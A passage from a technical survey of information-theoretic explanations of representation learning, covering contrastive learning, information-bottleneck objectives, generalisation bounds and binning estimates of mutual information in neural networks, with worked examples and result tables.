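The amount of information may still matter. Wang, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022), argue that contrastive training discards too much of it. A representation Z, computed from one view X₁, is sufficient for the other view X₂ if it keeps everything that X₁ reveals about X₂. It is also minimal if it keeps only what the views share, so that I(Z;X₁|X₂) = 0. Because contrastive training gets all its supervision from the other view, they expect it to produce a representation close to the minimal sufficient one.

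Their first theorem gives the price for a later task with label Y:

I(X₁;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X₁;Y|X₂)

The minimal representation of the first view loses exactly the label information that the first view contains and the second doesn't. In the ten-bit example, suppose the first view shows bits 1 to 6 and the second shows bits 5 to 10. The minimal representation then keeps only bits 5 and 6, which is enough to predict the label perfectly if the label is bit 5 but useless if the label is bit 1.

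The theorem assumes that an encoder can isolate the information two views share, which is sometimes impossible. If X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy flipped 11% of the time, they share half a bit of information, but an encoder must keep all of X₁ to preserve it. The minimal sufficient representation then contains one bit, twice the information that the views share.

A second theorem states that the Bayes error is at most 1 − e^(−H(Y|Z)), with H in nats, and that this bound is higher for the minimal representation than for one that keeps extra label information. A higher upper bound doesn't imply a higher error, as the examples with flipped and erased labels showed. But in cases like the ten-bit one, where the minimal representation can be computed from the richer one, the richer one's Bayes error is never higher.

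The proposed remedy adds input information back by maximising

I(Z₁;Z₂) + λ [I(X₁;Z₁) + I(X₂;Z₂)]

The team implemented the added terms in two ways. One trains a decoder to reconstruct each view from its representation, and the other adds noise to the representations and pushes those of different images apart. The team applied each version to SimCLR, a standard method that uses InfoNCE on two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image, and to two methods that work without negatives. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for SimCLR with and without reconstruction.

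| Trained on | Tested on | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |
| STL-10 | STL-10 | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| STL-10 | Flowers | 49.4% | 60.5% |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 80.3% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 59.9% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet | Flowers | 93.5% | 94.5% |

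Adding information back made almost no difference on the dataset used for training but a large difference on some others. For flowers, the gain was about 11 points after training on the small datasets but only one point after training on ImageNet, where the encoder was already good. Average precision for object detection on a standard benchmark also rose from 45.5 to 48.1.

Three further observations fit the explanation. As training of plain SimCLR lengthened from 100 to 600 passes over the data, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose while its average accuracy on other datasets fell, as one would expect if it were gradually discarding information the views don't share. Penalties designed to remove unshared information, including one from Federici and colleagues, changed little, perhaps because little remained to remove. Accuracy rose and then fell as λ increased from 0.001 to 10, so adding too much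 information did harm. Pushing representations apart also helped encoders trained with labels on CIFAR-10, raising accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2% and leaving accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged.

The team didn't measure input information but assumed that it increases with λ. Reconstruction also changes how a representation arranges the information it holds, and pushing images apart does so quite directly. The gains could therefore come from making existing information usable by a linear probe. Wang, Guo and colleagues state that their theory presupposes information in its most suitable form, a condition that Tschannen and colleagues showed can fail.

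### Keeping track of the augmentation

If contrastive training randomly alters the colours in two views of a flower, the encoder learns to ignore colour, which a later classifier of flowers may need. One response is to train the encoder to predict which alteration was applied, so that its representation has to retain that information. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, tested this approach with seven alterations of CIFAR-10 images. Linear probes reached more than 60% accuracy on encoders trained to predict rotations or vertical flips. For the other five alterations, accuracy was hardly better than the 34% of a network with random weights.

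Success at the prediction task didn't explain the difference. The encoder learned to tell grey images from coloured ones almost perfectly, but learned almost nothing about classes from doing so. In an extreme case, where the alteration appended its own code to the image, an encoder could keep all the information about the alteration by copying the code, and a classifier using the encoder's output could still do no better than chance.

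Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the success of rotation prediction to a statistical effect called explaining away. The class of an image and the angle of a random rotation are independent, but they become dependent once the rotated image is known, since anyone who recognises a horse can tell which way up it should be. Training an encoder to predict the angle therefore encourages it to learn features that identify horses. In a controlled test, also training the network to recognise classes slightly improved its rotation predictions, and training it to hide the class worsened them by a larger margin. So the information that a training task explicitly requires may be nuisance information, and the benefit for classification comes from what the encoder has to learn to predict it.

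### Setting the amount of information directly

Variational autoencoders allow a more direct test. Such a network encodes an image as a noisy code and decodes it again, and the noise keeps the input information finite. Xiao and Bamler (2023), in *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders*, used codes with two layers, a coarse one and a fine one that refines it, and gave each its own penalty:

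loss = reconstruction error + β₂ × (rate of the coarse layer) + β₁ × (extra rate of the fine layer)

A layer's rate is an upper limit on how much information it holds about the input. Lowering β₂ lets more information into the coarse layer, and lowering β₁ lets the fine layer take over more of the detail. The team trained 441 models for each dataset and network design, varying the penalties β₁ and β₂ over a grid from 0.1 to 10, and then trained four kinds of classifier on the codes.

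A form of Fano's inequality gives an upper limit on accuracy that rises with the rate, the amount of information allowed into the code. Whether accuracy itself rose with the rate depended on the classifier and the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, flexible classifiers became more accurate as the rate of the coarse layer rose. Linear classifiers, and classifiers on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, did better when the fine layer held more of the detail. Xiao and Bamler suggest that a limited classifier cannot handle a very detailed code, and that moving detail to the fine layer keeps the coarse code simple.

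Support vector machines are a standard type of classifier, and their best accuracy across all the models shows how much depends on the pairing. The fine layer has more information about the image but also more dimensions.

| Dataset and classifier | Coarse layer | Fine layer |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, straight boundaries | 27.9% | 49.8% |
| SVHN, curved boundaries | 77.6% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10, curved boundaries | 53.2% | 45.6% |

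Switching to the richer layer on the same house numbers added 22 points for one classifier and took 18 away from the other. The theory doesn't fully match the experiment because the ceiling applies to the noisy codes, but the classifiers were given the most probable code for each image, without the noise. The rate doesn't limit how much information that code contains.

### Rival explanations in 2025 and 2026

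Ryu and colleagues made the most direct test so far of whether better estimates of information lead to better encoders. InfoNCE only asks which candidate is the true partner, so multiplying every candidate's score by the same factor changes nothing. The critic therefore learns the ratio

p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))

only up to an unknown factor. This ratio measures how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance, and mutual information is the average of its logarithm over true pairs. Ryu and colleagues added one more option for the critic to choose, that none of the candidates is a partner, which pins the factor down. Their estimates of mutual information became much more accurate. The encoders did not improve: the correction brought no gain in performance on later tasks.

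They conclude that contrastive training works by learning the ratio in a structured form. With an inner-product critic, the encoders must express the ratio for every pair of views through the inner product of two vectors. Views that tend to occur with the same partners then get similar representations, which helps a linear classifier. The average of the ratio's logarithm doesn't show which views resemble each other, so estimating it more accurately needn't help. This explanation makes the metric-learning idea more precise by identifying the similarity that the encoder learns.

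Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, defend the information view. They start from another lower bound, the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(Z₁;Z₂) ≥ E[f over true pairs] − log E[e^f over independent pairs]

The first term rewards agreement between two views of one image. The second penalises agreement between unrelated images, and without it an encoder could give every image the same representation. SimCLR uses both terms. Barlow Twins and VICReg replace the second with penalties on the variance of the representations or the correlations between their coordinates. BYOL and SimSiam omit the second term, but they update one of two encoder branches at a time and add a small predictor network, which Sabby and colleagues interpret as an implicit substitute for the missing term.

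The derivation explains design choices that had looked like tricks. Sabby and colleagues also built basic methods directly from it, and these were competitive with existing methods on later tasks. But the argument for updating one branch at a time assumes that the objective is concave, which holds for deep networks at best near a local optimum, and that a second term hardly changes with the encoder's weights. They call these assumptions idealised. The derivation is good evidence that these methods share an objective, but not that the amount of information explains their accuracy.

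*Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) still presents as a lemma that minimising the InfoNCE loss is equivalent to maximising mutual information, but its proof establishes only that the loss gives a lower bound on mutual information. Raising this bound guarantees an increase in mutual information only if the bound exceeds the previous true value, which never happens with invertible encoders.

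Mutual information may be more useful for choosing the views than for judging the encoder. *Mutual Information guided Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method that pairs an image patch with another patch from the same scene, selected for high estimated mutual information. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, selected patches improved accuracy more consistently than random patches from the same scene, which helped only sometimes.

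*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) proposes that agreement between views of one image groups different images into classes because strong augmentation makes views of different images in a class overlap. A tight crop of one car's wheel may look much like a crop of another's, so training that pulls together the crops within each photograph also pulls the two cars together. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) summarises a related account, which attributes InfoNCE's success to a balance between alignment (views of one image lie close together) and uniformity (representations spread out evenly).

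Shared information may also be too little for systems that combine images, sound and text. *HRIL* (2026) proves, within a model of hidden factors, that matching inputs in pairs misses label information that exists only in their combination, as when the label depends on whether two bits differ. Shared information can also include irrelevant features. *Minimal Semantic Sufficiency Meets Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that even a minimal representation may retain them, particularly when the data come from varied sources. For example, two crops of a pencil sketch share the pencil strokes, which don't help in recognising the same object in a photograph. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) argues that contrastive training drops information unique to one type of input, while InfoMax-style training keeps too much irrelevant information.

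No single theory yet covers all these findings, but *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) connects several of them. It relates performance on a later task to how nearly sufficient the encoder is and how much error the augmentation introduces. Better training can reduce only the first problem, since an augmentation that scrambles colour removes information a colour-based task needs, however well the encoder learns. The theory includes no penalty for redundant information. It describes encoders that fit the training objective as well as possible, but doesn't predict which encoder a particular training algorithm will find.

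## When training data are limited: does discarding information help?

Discarding information about the input can lower the error on new inputs when training examples are scarce, because it leaves the classifier fewer chance patterns to fit. But it doesn't guarantee a small gap between training and test error, since an encoder can discard almost everything about the input and still memorise the training labels. Proofs that cover learned encoders therefore need a further condition, such as a limit on how much the encoder depends on its training data. In experiments, networks that retain less information about the input have tended to have smaller gaps, but a measure that doesn't use the representation has predicted the gap better.

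### Training error and the generalisation gap

A classifier's error on new inputs is the sum of two parts:

test error = training error + generalisation gap

Compression can change both training error and the gap between training and test error. If the encoder merges inputs from different classes, the classifier must assign them the same label, so training error rises. If it merges inputs from the same class, what the classifier learns from one training example also applies to the inputs merged with it, so the gap shrinks.

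The ten-bit example shows both effects. Suppose the classifier is a lookup table that stores the most common label for each value of Z that appears in 100 training examples, and guesses at random for any other value.

| What Z keeps | Input information | Training error | Generalisation gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy copy of the first bit, flipped 11% of the time | 0.5 bits | 11% | 0 | 11% |
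| The first bit | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| The first five bits | 5 | 0% | 2 points | 2% |
| The first seven bits | 7 | 0% | 23 points | 23% |
| All ten bits | 10 | 0% | 45 points | 45% |

Compressing from ten bits to one removes the gap, while compressing further raises the training error. The gap grows quickly with the number of bits because k bits have 2^k possible values and the table needs an example of each. The learner described at the start, which was built on the assumption that the label equals one of the ten bits, reached an error of 0.2% with the same representation and only ten examples. The harm from extra input information therefore depends heavily on how the classifier learns.

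### From an exponential bound to a linear one

Early theory assumed something close to the lookup table. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby bounded the error that sampling causes in an estimate of label information. Let Î(Y;Z) be the label information calculated from the learned label probabilities instead of the true ones. With |Y| classes and m training examples, Foggo, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers from Sampling*, give the bound, up to a constant, as

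|I(Y;Z) − Î(Y;Z)| ≤ √(|Y|/2m) · 2^I(X;Z)

Each extra bit of input information doubles the right-hand side, and offsetting that increase takes four times as many examples. With ten classes and 50,000 examples, the square root is 0.01. Ignoring the constant, the possible loss is about 0.3 bits when I(X;Z) is 5 bits. When I(X;Z) is 10 bits, the possible loss is also about 10 bits, which is useless as a limit because the label has only 3.32 bits of entropy.

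Foggo and colleagues replaced this with a bound that has no hidden constant:

|I(Y;Z) − Î(Y;Z)| ≤ δ · I(X;Z) + h(δ)

Here h is the entropy of a biased coin, as in Fano's inequality, and δ is the average error of the learned label probabilities. For one input, this error is half the sum of |p(y|x) − p̂(y|x)| over the classes. If the input determines the label, δ is the total probability the model gives to wrong labels, averaged over inputs.

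The proof starts from the identity I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|Y). The encoder is the same under the true and the learned label probabilities, so I(X;Z) cancels and only the nuisance information, I(X;Z|Y), can differ. The team then pairs a true label with a learned label for each input so that the two agree as often as possible, with probability 1 − δ. Matching labels contribute equally to both sides of the comparison, so the difference comes from mismatches, where it is at most I(X;Z). This gives the first term. The second term, h(δ), covers the uncertainty about whether the two labels agree.

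The table compares the two bounds for ten classes. The value δ = 5% is only an illustration and does not follow from the number of examples.

| Input information | Early bound, 50,000 examples | Linear bound, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | about 10,000 | 1.3 |

The new bound is linear only if δ stays fixed, and Foggo and colleagues note that δ may depend on I(X;Z). It does for the lookup table. With 100 examples, δ is 2% when Z has five bits and 45% when it has ten, so the exponential growth has moved to the factor containing δ.

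The team therefore also derived a bound on δ that shrinks roughly as 1/√m and does not depend explicitly on the size of the network. Its version for finite samples assumes that the learned probabilities vary continuously and linearly with the distribution of the training data. The team proved continuity for gradient descent under certain conditions, but did not prove linearity. The bound also contains an unknown quantity, which the team had to estimate from the data in its tests.

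If δ does behave this way, the case for compression depends on the amount of data. Foggo and colleagues studied an artificial problem resembling handwritten digits, with ten classes and 21 bits of input entropy. Under their new bound, compression would provide almost no benefit with 5,000 or 10,000 examples but a substantial benefit with 2,000. The early bound favoured keeping only about 5 bits even with 10,000 examples. When they made the input entropy much larger, compression became important under the new bound too.

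A designer can limit input information through the network's architecture. Foggo and Yu calculated the most input information that various networks can hold when their outputs are noisy and their weights are limited. In a fully connected network, the width of the narrowest layer has the most influence on this maximum. For a linear layer with Gaussian inputs, tightening the limits removes the directions with the least variance first. As with Linsker's filters, the calculation doesn't use the labels, so the network could lose a direction that the classifier needs.

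### A lemma linking high input information to low error

Label information isn't classification error, so a bound on its loss needs another step. Foggo and Yu (2019), in *Analyzing Data Selection Techniques with Tools from the Theory of Information Losses*, supply one in a lemma that appears to favour high input information. It makes three main assumptions:

- The input determines the label, so I(X;Y) = H(Y).
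- An algorithm produces both the encoder and the classifier from the training sample.
- When the classifier is wrong, at least α bits of uncertainty about the label remain, with α above zero. This requires more than two classes, because with two, a wrong guess reveals the right answer.

The information loss compares Z with Z*, the best representation that has no more input information than Z:

information loss = I(Y;Z*) − I(Y;Z)

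The lemma states that for a small t > 0, if I(X;Z) exceeds some threshold, then

probability of error ≤ (information loss + t) / α

The proof resembles that of Fano's inequality. Let E = 1 when the prediction is wrong. (The paper's definition has this the wrong way round, but its proof needs E = 1 to mean a mistake.) Mistakes leave at least α bits of uncertainty and happen with probability P(E = 1), so P(E = 1) · α ≤ H(Y|Z). The remaining uncertainty then splits into two parts:

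H(Y|Z) = [H(Y) − I(Y;Z*)] + [I(Y;Z*) − I(Y;Z)]

The first part is the uncertainty that even the best representation of that size would leave, and it falls below t once I(X;Z) is high enough. The second part is the information loss.

The threshold is low because the input determines the label, so Z* can be the label itself, which takes only H(Y) bits. For ten equally likely classes, the first part is zero from 3.32 bits upwards, and retaining more information about the input does not improve the guarantee. The guarantee then depends only on the information loss.

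That loss can be large even when input information is high. Suppose the input consists of one of ten equally likely labels and twenty unrelated bits, and an algorithm produces an encoder that keeps only the twenty bits. Input information is 20 bits, far above the threshold, but the information loss is 3.32 bits and the error is 90%. The lemma still holds because its upper limit is above 100%.

The problem remains even with a better encoder, one that maximises label information as calculated from the learned probabilities. The linear bound limits that encoder's information loss to about 2(δ · I(X;Z) + h(δ)). With δ = 1% and the most favourable α for ten classes, log₂ 9, the lemma then guarantees an error below about 8% at 5 bits of input information and below 37% at 50 bits, but gives no useful limit at 150 bits. Past the threshold, the combined guarantee gets weaker as input information rises.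 This doesn't show that the error itself rises, since the error may be far below the limit.

### A bound on the gap in log loss

Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, bounded the generalisation gap directly, but for log loss instead of classification error. They chose log loss because it also reflects how well the predicted probabilities match reality. For an encoder that adds noise and n training examples, the main term of their bound grows as

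√I(X;Z) · log n / √n

Going from 10 to 40 bits of input information doubles this term. The same change would multiply the early bound by about a billion.

The theorem assumes that inputs come from a region of finite volume, that the encoder's output distribution changes continuously with the input, and that the classifier never gives any label zero probability. It also requires a finite set of networks that approximates, to any chosen accuracy, every network that training could produce. The bound takes the worst case over this set, so it can cover an encoder learned from the same data. However, the bound can still be large when the trained network retains little information about the input.

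The formula also leaves out a factor that may be very large. The proof divides the input space into cells and multiplies the main term by 1 over the probability of the rarest cell. This factor is at least the number of cells. Larger cells reduce it but increase another term, the variation of the loss within a cell. For photographs, keeping that variation small could require an extremely large number of cells. Vera and colleagues say that their bound may not be the tightest and is meant to show which quantities matter.

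So they also tested whether input information tracks the gap in practice, using images from MNIST and CIFAR. The experiments covered three kinds of noisy encoder: one with Gaussian noise, one that multiplies its outputs by random factors (information dropout), and restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network with random binary units. Input information reflected the gap's behavior in all three. This supports using it as a warning sign of overfitting in such models, but is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, whose encoders add no noise after training.

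### When the encoder learns from the same data

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, distinguish between an encoder fixed in advance and one learned from the classifier's own training data. For a fixed encoder, they prove that with high probability the gap is at most of order

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n)

This result applies to any bounded loss, including classification error. It covers a probe on a frozen encoder if the encoder's training data were independent of the probe's. It depends on the nuisance information an encoder keeps rather than all the information it keeps about the input, so it doesn't penalise an encoder for keeping label information.

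The proof uses a standard result from information theory that, among inputs of one class, a deterministic encoder's output almost always falls in a "typical" set of about 2^I(X;Z|Y) values. The gap over a finite set of values grows with the logarithm of their number, so the exponential becomes a term linear in I(X;Z|Y).

But the omitted constants can be very large. Suppose the input is 30 fair bits, the label is the first bit, and the encoder keeps all 30. A lookup table with 100 million examples has no training error but a test error of about 46%, because the examples cover fewer than a tenth of the possible inputs. Without its constants, the formula would give a gap of about 0.05 percentage points. The constants stay bounded, up to logarithmic factors, as n grows, so the bound eventually becomes small, but it doesn't guarantee a small gap for a lookup table with too few examples.

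An encoder learned from the training data can memorise the training set in its weights while discarding nearly everything about each new image. For example, it could output the correct label for every training image and 0 for every other image. With binary labels, its output contains at most one bit of information about the input. Training error is zero, but test error is about 50% if the two labels are equally common. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to refute an earlier conjecture that low I(X;Z) alone guarantees a small gap between training and test error.

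Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second term for learned encoders. Roughly, the gap is at most of order

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set) + 1) / n)

The new term measures how much the trained encoder reveals about its training data. For the memorising encoder, the term grows at least in proportion to n, so the bound gives no guarantee, as it should. The term is zero if the algorithm would have produced the same encoder from any training set.

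The bound holds for every layer, and the layer with the lowest total gives the strongest guarantee. Later layers usually keep less nuisance information, but the encoder that produces them has more weights and can depend more on the training set. Pretraining on other data may reduce that dependence.

Keeping little nuisance information is one way to get a small generalisation gap, but Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that it isn't the only one. Transformers are a clear example, since in exact arithmetic their states keep the whole prompt even when they generalise well.

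The team first tested the theory on 216 small networks that sorted points in a plane into five classes. Training held an estimate of input information roughly constant, but the gap in log loss still varied. Estimated nuisance information correlated with the gap at 0.38, and adding the encoder term raised the correlation only to 0.41.

In a larger test, the team trained 540 image networks on samples of 15,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, batch size and amount of weight decay. The combined measure had a correlation of 0.76 with the gap in classification error, compared with 0.57 for the lowest amount of information about the input in any layer. Because the networks were deterministic, the team had to add noise to their representations to get informative estimates, and the results depended partly on how it chose the noise.

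### Measuring what training adds to the network

The encoder term is hard to estimate because it requires comparing networks trained on many datasets. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a replacement based on minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The average length of any prefix-free code for the network's weights is at least as large as the encoder term, so if the weights have a short code, the encoder can't have memorised much.

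The team estimates that length by dividing the training data into 40 blocks of increasing size. The network predicts the labels in each block before training on it, and the team sums the log losses of these predictions. The prequential regret is this sum minus the log loss of the final network on all the training data. It is closely related to the area under the loss curve that Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity.

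Yang and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least the average description length of the trained weights. They assume that the final network gives the training labels a sufficiently high probability, which fails if the network fits the data badly. They also assume that many sets of labels could have led to the same weights, which fails if the network memorises the data so thoroughly that the weights identify every label.

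The team trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same range of settings as Kawaguchi's team. The table shows how well the regret and the earlier measures predicted the gap in classification error. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only rankings.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Input information, average over layers | 0.18 | 0.74 |
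| Input information, lowest layer | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Information between all weights and the training set | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Nuisance information plus encoder term, lowest layer | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Input information averaged over layers ranked the networks almost as well as the combined measure. Both did worse than the regret, which is computed without using the representation. On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the regret's correlations with the gap were again about 0.9 or higher. Three networks that fitted their training data very badly had negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a description length.

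The strong correlation is partly to be expected, because the regret adds up losses on examples that the network has not yet trained on. It therefore partly measures generalisation directly, only with smaller training sets. This makes the regret a useful predictor, but it also makes the correlation weaker evidence that a short description causes a small gap.

The paper's formal guarantees don't settle the matter either. They assume a fixed collection of examples, randomly split into m for training and n for testing, and include a term for the number of bits needed to describe the split. This term alone makes the guarantees too weak. The version for deterministic training can't rule out a network that makes no training errors but gets every test example wrong. A random split would put all n errors in the test set with probability 1 divided by the number of possible splits, and the bound excludes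 only outcomes less likely than a fraction of that. It therefore always allows 100% test error, however small the regret.

### When the input determines the label

The bounds do not show whether the information bottleneck is a good way to choose what to discard. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) describes three problems that arise when each input has only one possible label. This is true of most training sets, even if annotators sometimes disagree, because each image usually appears once with one label.

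The problems come from the shape of the trade-off between input information and label information. A representation with r bits of information about the input can have at most r bits about the label, up to the label entropy H(Y). Plotted against r, this maximum is a straight line that rises until r reaches H(Y) and then stays flat.

The first problem is that changing β doesn't compress the representation gradually. When we minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z), every β above 1 leads to the corner of the graph, where Z is equivalent to the label. Every β below 1 leads to an empty representation, and at β = 1 all points on the rising line are equally good. Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest maximising I(Y;Z) − γ I(X;Z)² instead. The best representation then keeps 1/(2γ) bits, up to H(Y), so changing γ changes the amount of compression. If the aim is only to reach the corner, though, the original objective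 works well because any β above 1 leads there.

A representation can be optimal for the bottleneck without being useful. One optimal encoder outputs the label with some probability and a fixed symbol otherwise, like the erased label described earlier. Any other encoder that depends only on the label is also on the rising line, because it retains no nuisance information. For ten equally likely classes, three such encoders that each retain about 2 bits have very different errors.

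| What Z records | Input information | Label information | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, replaced by a random wrong one 19% of the time | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits | 19% |
| The label, erased 40% of the time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Which of two pairs or two trios the class belongs to | 2.0 | 2.0 | 60% |

The bottleneck objective scores these encoders almost equally, although the last has three times the error of the first.

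The third problem concerns networks with several layers. If a classifier makes no mistakes, Fano's inequality implies that every layer has all the information about the label. Later layers may have less information about the input than earlier ones, but they can't have lost label information in exchange, which is the trade-off an earlier theory of deep learning had proposed.

All three problems persist approximately when the label is almost certain given the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues also demonstrated them on handwritten digits, using a noisy representation of only two numbers. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed representation that kept about 11.5 bits of information about the input, ten compact clusters, one for each digit, and a single cluster for everything. The squared penalty also produced intermediate solutions with six or three clusters,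 but the groupings weren't meaningful. In one run, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third, while other runs grouped the digits differently.

These results concern the best representation for a known distribution, so they don't contradict the idea that compression helps when data are scarce. The team says that compression may still improve generalisation.

### The bottleneck as a training objective

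*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) raises the more practical objection that gradient descent often can't minimise I(X;Z) in a deterministic network. With continuous inputs and common smooth activation functions, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost all weights. With a finite training set, it changes only when two examples start or stop sharing a representation, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, if 50,000 different images all have different representations, I(X;Z) is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and small changes to the weights leave it the same.

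Even a network that reached the exact minimum wouldn't necessarily classify well. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks on inputs that fall into four separate ranges, with the class alternating from one range to the next. Both networks' outputs contain all the information about the label and the same amount of information about the input. But when a threshold of 0.5 turns each output into a prediction, one network is always right and the other does no better than chance.

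Robustness to noise can differ in the same way. In another of their examples, one network adds two input coordinates together and another uses only one. Both separate the classes perfectly and have the same bottleneck score, but a small disturbance of the input can make the first network confuse the classes while the second still separates them.

Adding noise to the encoder solves part of this problem, because it makes input information finite and lets it change smoothly with the weights. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) had already taken this approach. The method minimises

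average log loss + β × average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

β multiplies the penalty, so a larger β means more compression. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of the encoder's noisy output for an input x is from a reference distribution r that doesn't depend on the input, usually a standard Gaussian. The average KL is at least I(X;Z), and the log loss is at least H(Y|Z), so the method minimises an upper bound on a bottleneck objective. Both terms are practical to estimate and have useful gradients, unlike the exact quantities.

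*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* reports that a 256-number representation of handwritten digits needed only about 10 bits of information about the input at a good value of β. That is three times the entropy of the label, so most of what the representation kept was nuisance information. Allowing more input information improved performance on the training set but could lead to overfitting, as the theory predicts. Too strong a penalty on input information caused a sharp rise in error, and a representation of two numbers did much worse than one of 256. The paper also reports much better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

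In *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) derived an upper bound closer to the true bottleneck objective. Using this bound improved on the performance of earlier bottleneck networks and made classifiers considerably more robust to adversarial examples.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from discarding information. Amjad and Geiger attribute the success of such methods to how they depart from the exact bottleneck, such as by adding noise and using more convenient objectives. Noise makes the representations of nearby inputs overlap, so the classifier has to treat them similarly, which can improve robustness regardless of how many bits are discarded. The kind of information discarded also seems to matter. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dubois and colleagues, penalising only the nuisance information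 that the classifier could use helped more than an approximate penalty on I(X;Z).

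## How training changes what is retained

Training changes which inputs a network places close together. When researchers report that a network "compresses" its input during training, they have usually measured this change rather than a loss of exact mutual information. The measured information about the input falls in some networks and rises in others, and neither a fall nor a rise reliably goes with lower error. Two networks of the same design can also retain different information about the input if they are trained with different algorithms.

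### What an estimate of input information measures

The exact I(X;Z) of a network without noise is usually either infinite or equal to the logarithm of the number of examples, so we can learn almost nothing about training from it. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews 20 studies that tracked how much information representations held about the input and the label during training. For noiseless networks, these studies had to use estimators that blur the representation in some way.

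Binning, the most common method, divides the range of each coordinate into intervals and treats all representations in the same cell as identical. In Geiger's example, 512 training inputs are split equally among four classes, and each input is represented by two numbers. If each class forms a tight cluster, the estimates depend on the size of the cells.

| Size of the cells | Estimated input information | Estimated label information |
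|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the gaps between examples | 9 bits | 2 bits |
| Large enough for one class but not two | 2 | 2 |
| Large enough for all the examples | 0 | 0 |

The exact values for these examples are 9 bits and 2 bits in every row. Shrinking the whole representation affects the estimate in the same way as enlarging the cells by the same factor, even though shrinking is invertible. A fall in the estimate can therefore mean that the classes have formed clusters or only that the whole representation has shrunk. Estimators that add Gaussian noise have the same problem, because the spread of the noise acts like the cell size.

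Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, worked out the effect for a single neuron. The input X has a standard normal distribution, the neuron outputs tanh(wX), and 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1. The input determines the bin T, so the estimate is simply the entropy of the bins:

I(X;T) = H(T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the output lands in bin i. The formula gives these values:

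| Weight w | Estimated input information |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

With a small weight, the outputs cluster near zero. At w = 1 they spread almost evenly over the bins, and with a large weight nearly all of them are close to −1 or 1, so the binned output shows little more than the input's sign. A network whose weights grow during training would therefore seem to gain information about the input and then lose it. But tanh is invertible, so the exact information is infinite in all four rows. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and has no upper limit for positive ones, so with bins of fixed width, the estimated information keeps rising as the weight grows.

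An estimate from binned examples also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000. With that many examples, a layer that keeps 20 bits can get the same estimate as one that keeps a million. The McAllester and Stratos theorem mentioned earlier puts a similar limit on any lower bound that is reliable for all distributions.

Some published estimates can't be close to the true values. The exact information about the input never rises from one layer to the next, but Schiemer and Ye's binned estimate rose when a layer of two neurons fed into a layer of 12, because the wider layer has far more cells. Geiger also points to a digit classifier with a reported accuracy of 96.9% whose last layer was estimated to hold only about 1 bit of information about the label. For ten equally common digits, Fano's inequality requires at least 3.0 bits at that accuracy.

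### The claim that networks fit and then compress

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) started the debate over compression with *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained 50 networks on an artificial task with 4,096 equally likely 12-bit inputs and a binary label. Each network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh neurons, and they divided each neuron's output range into 30 bins.

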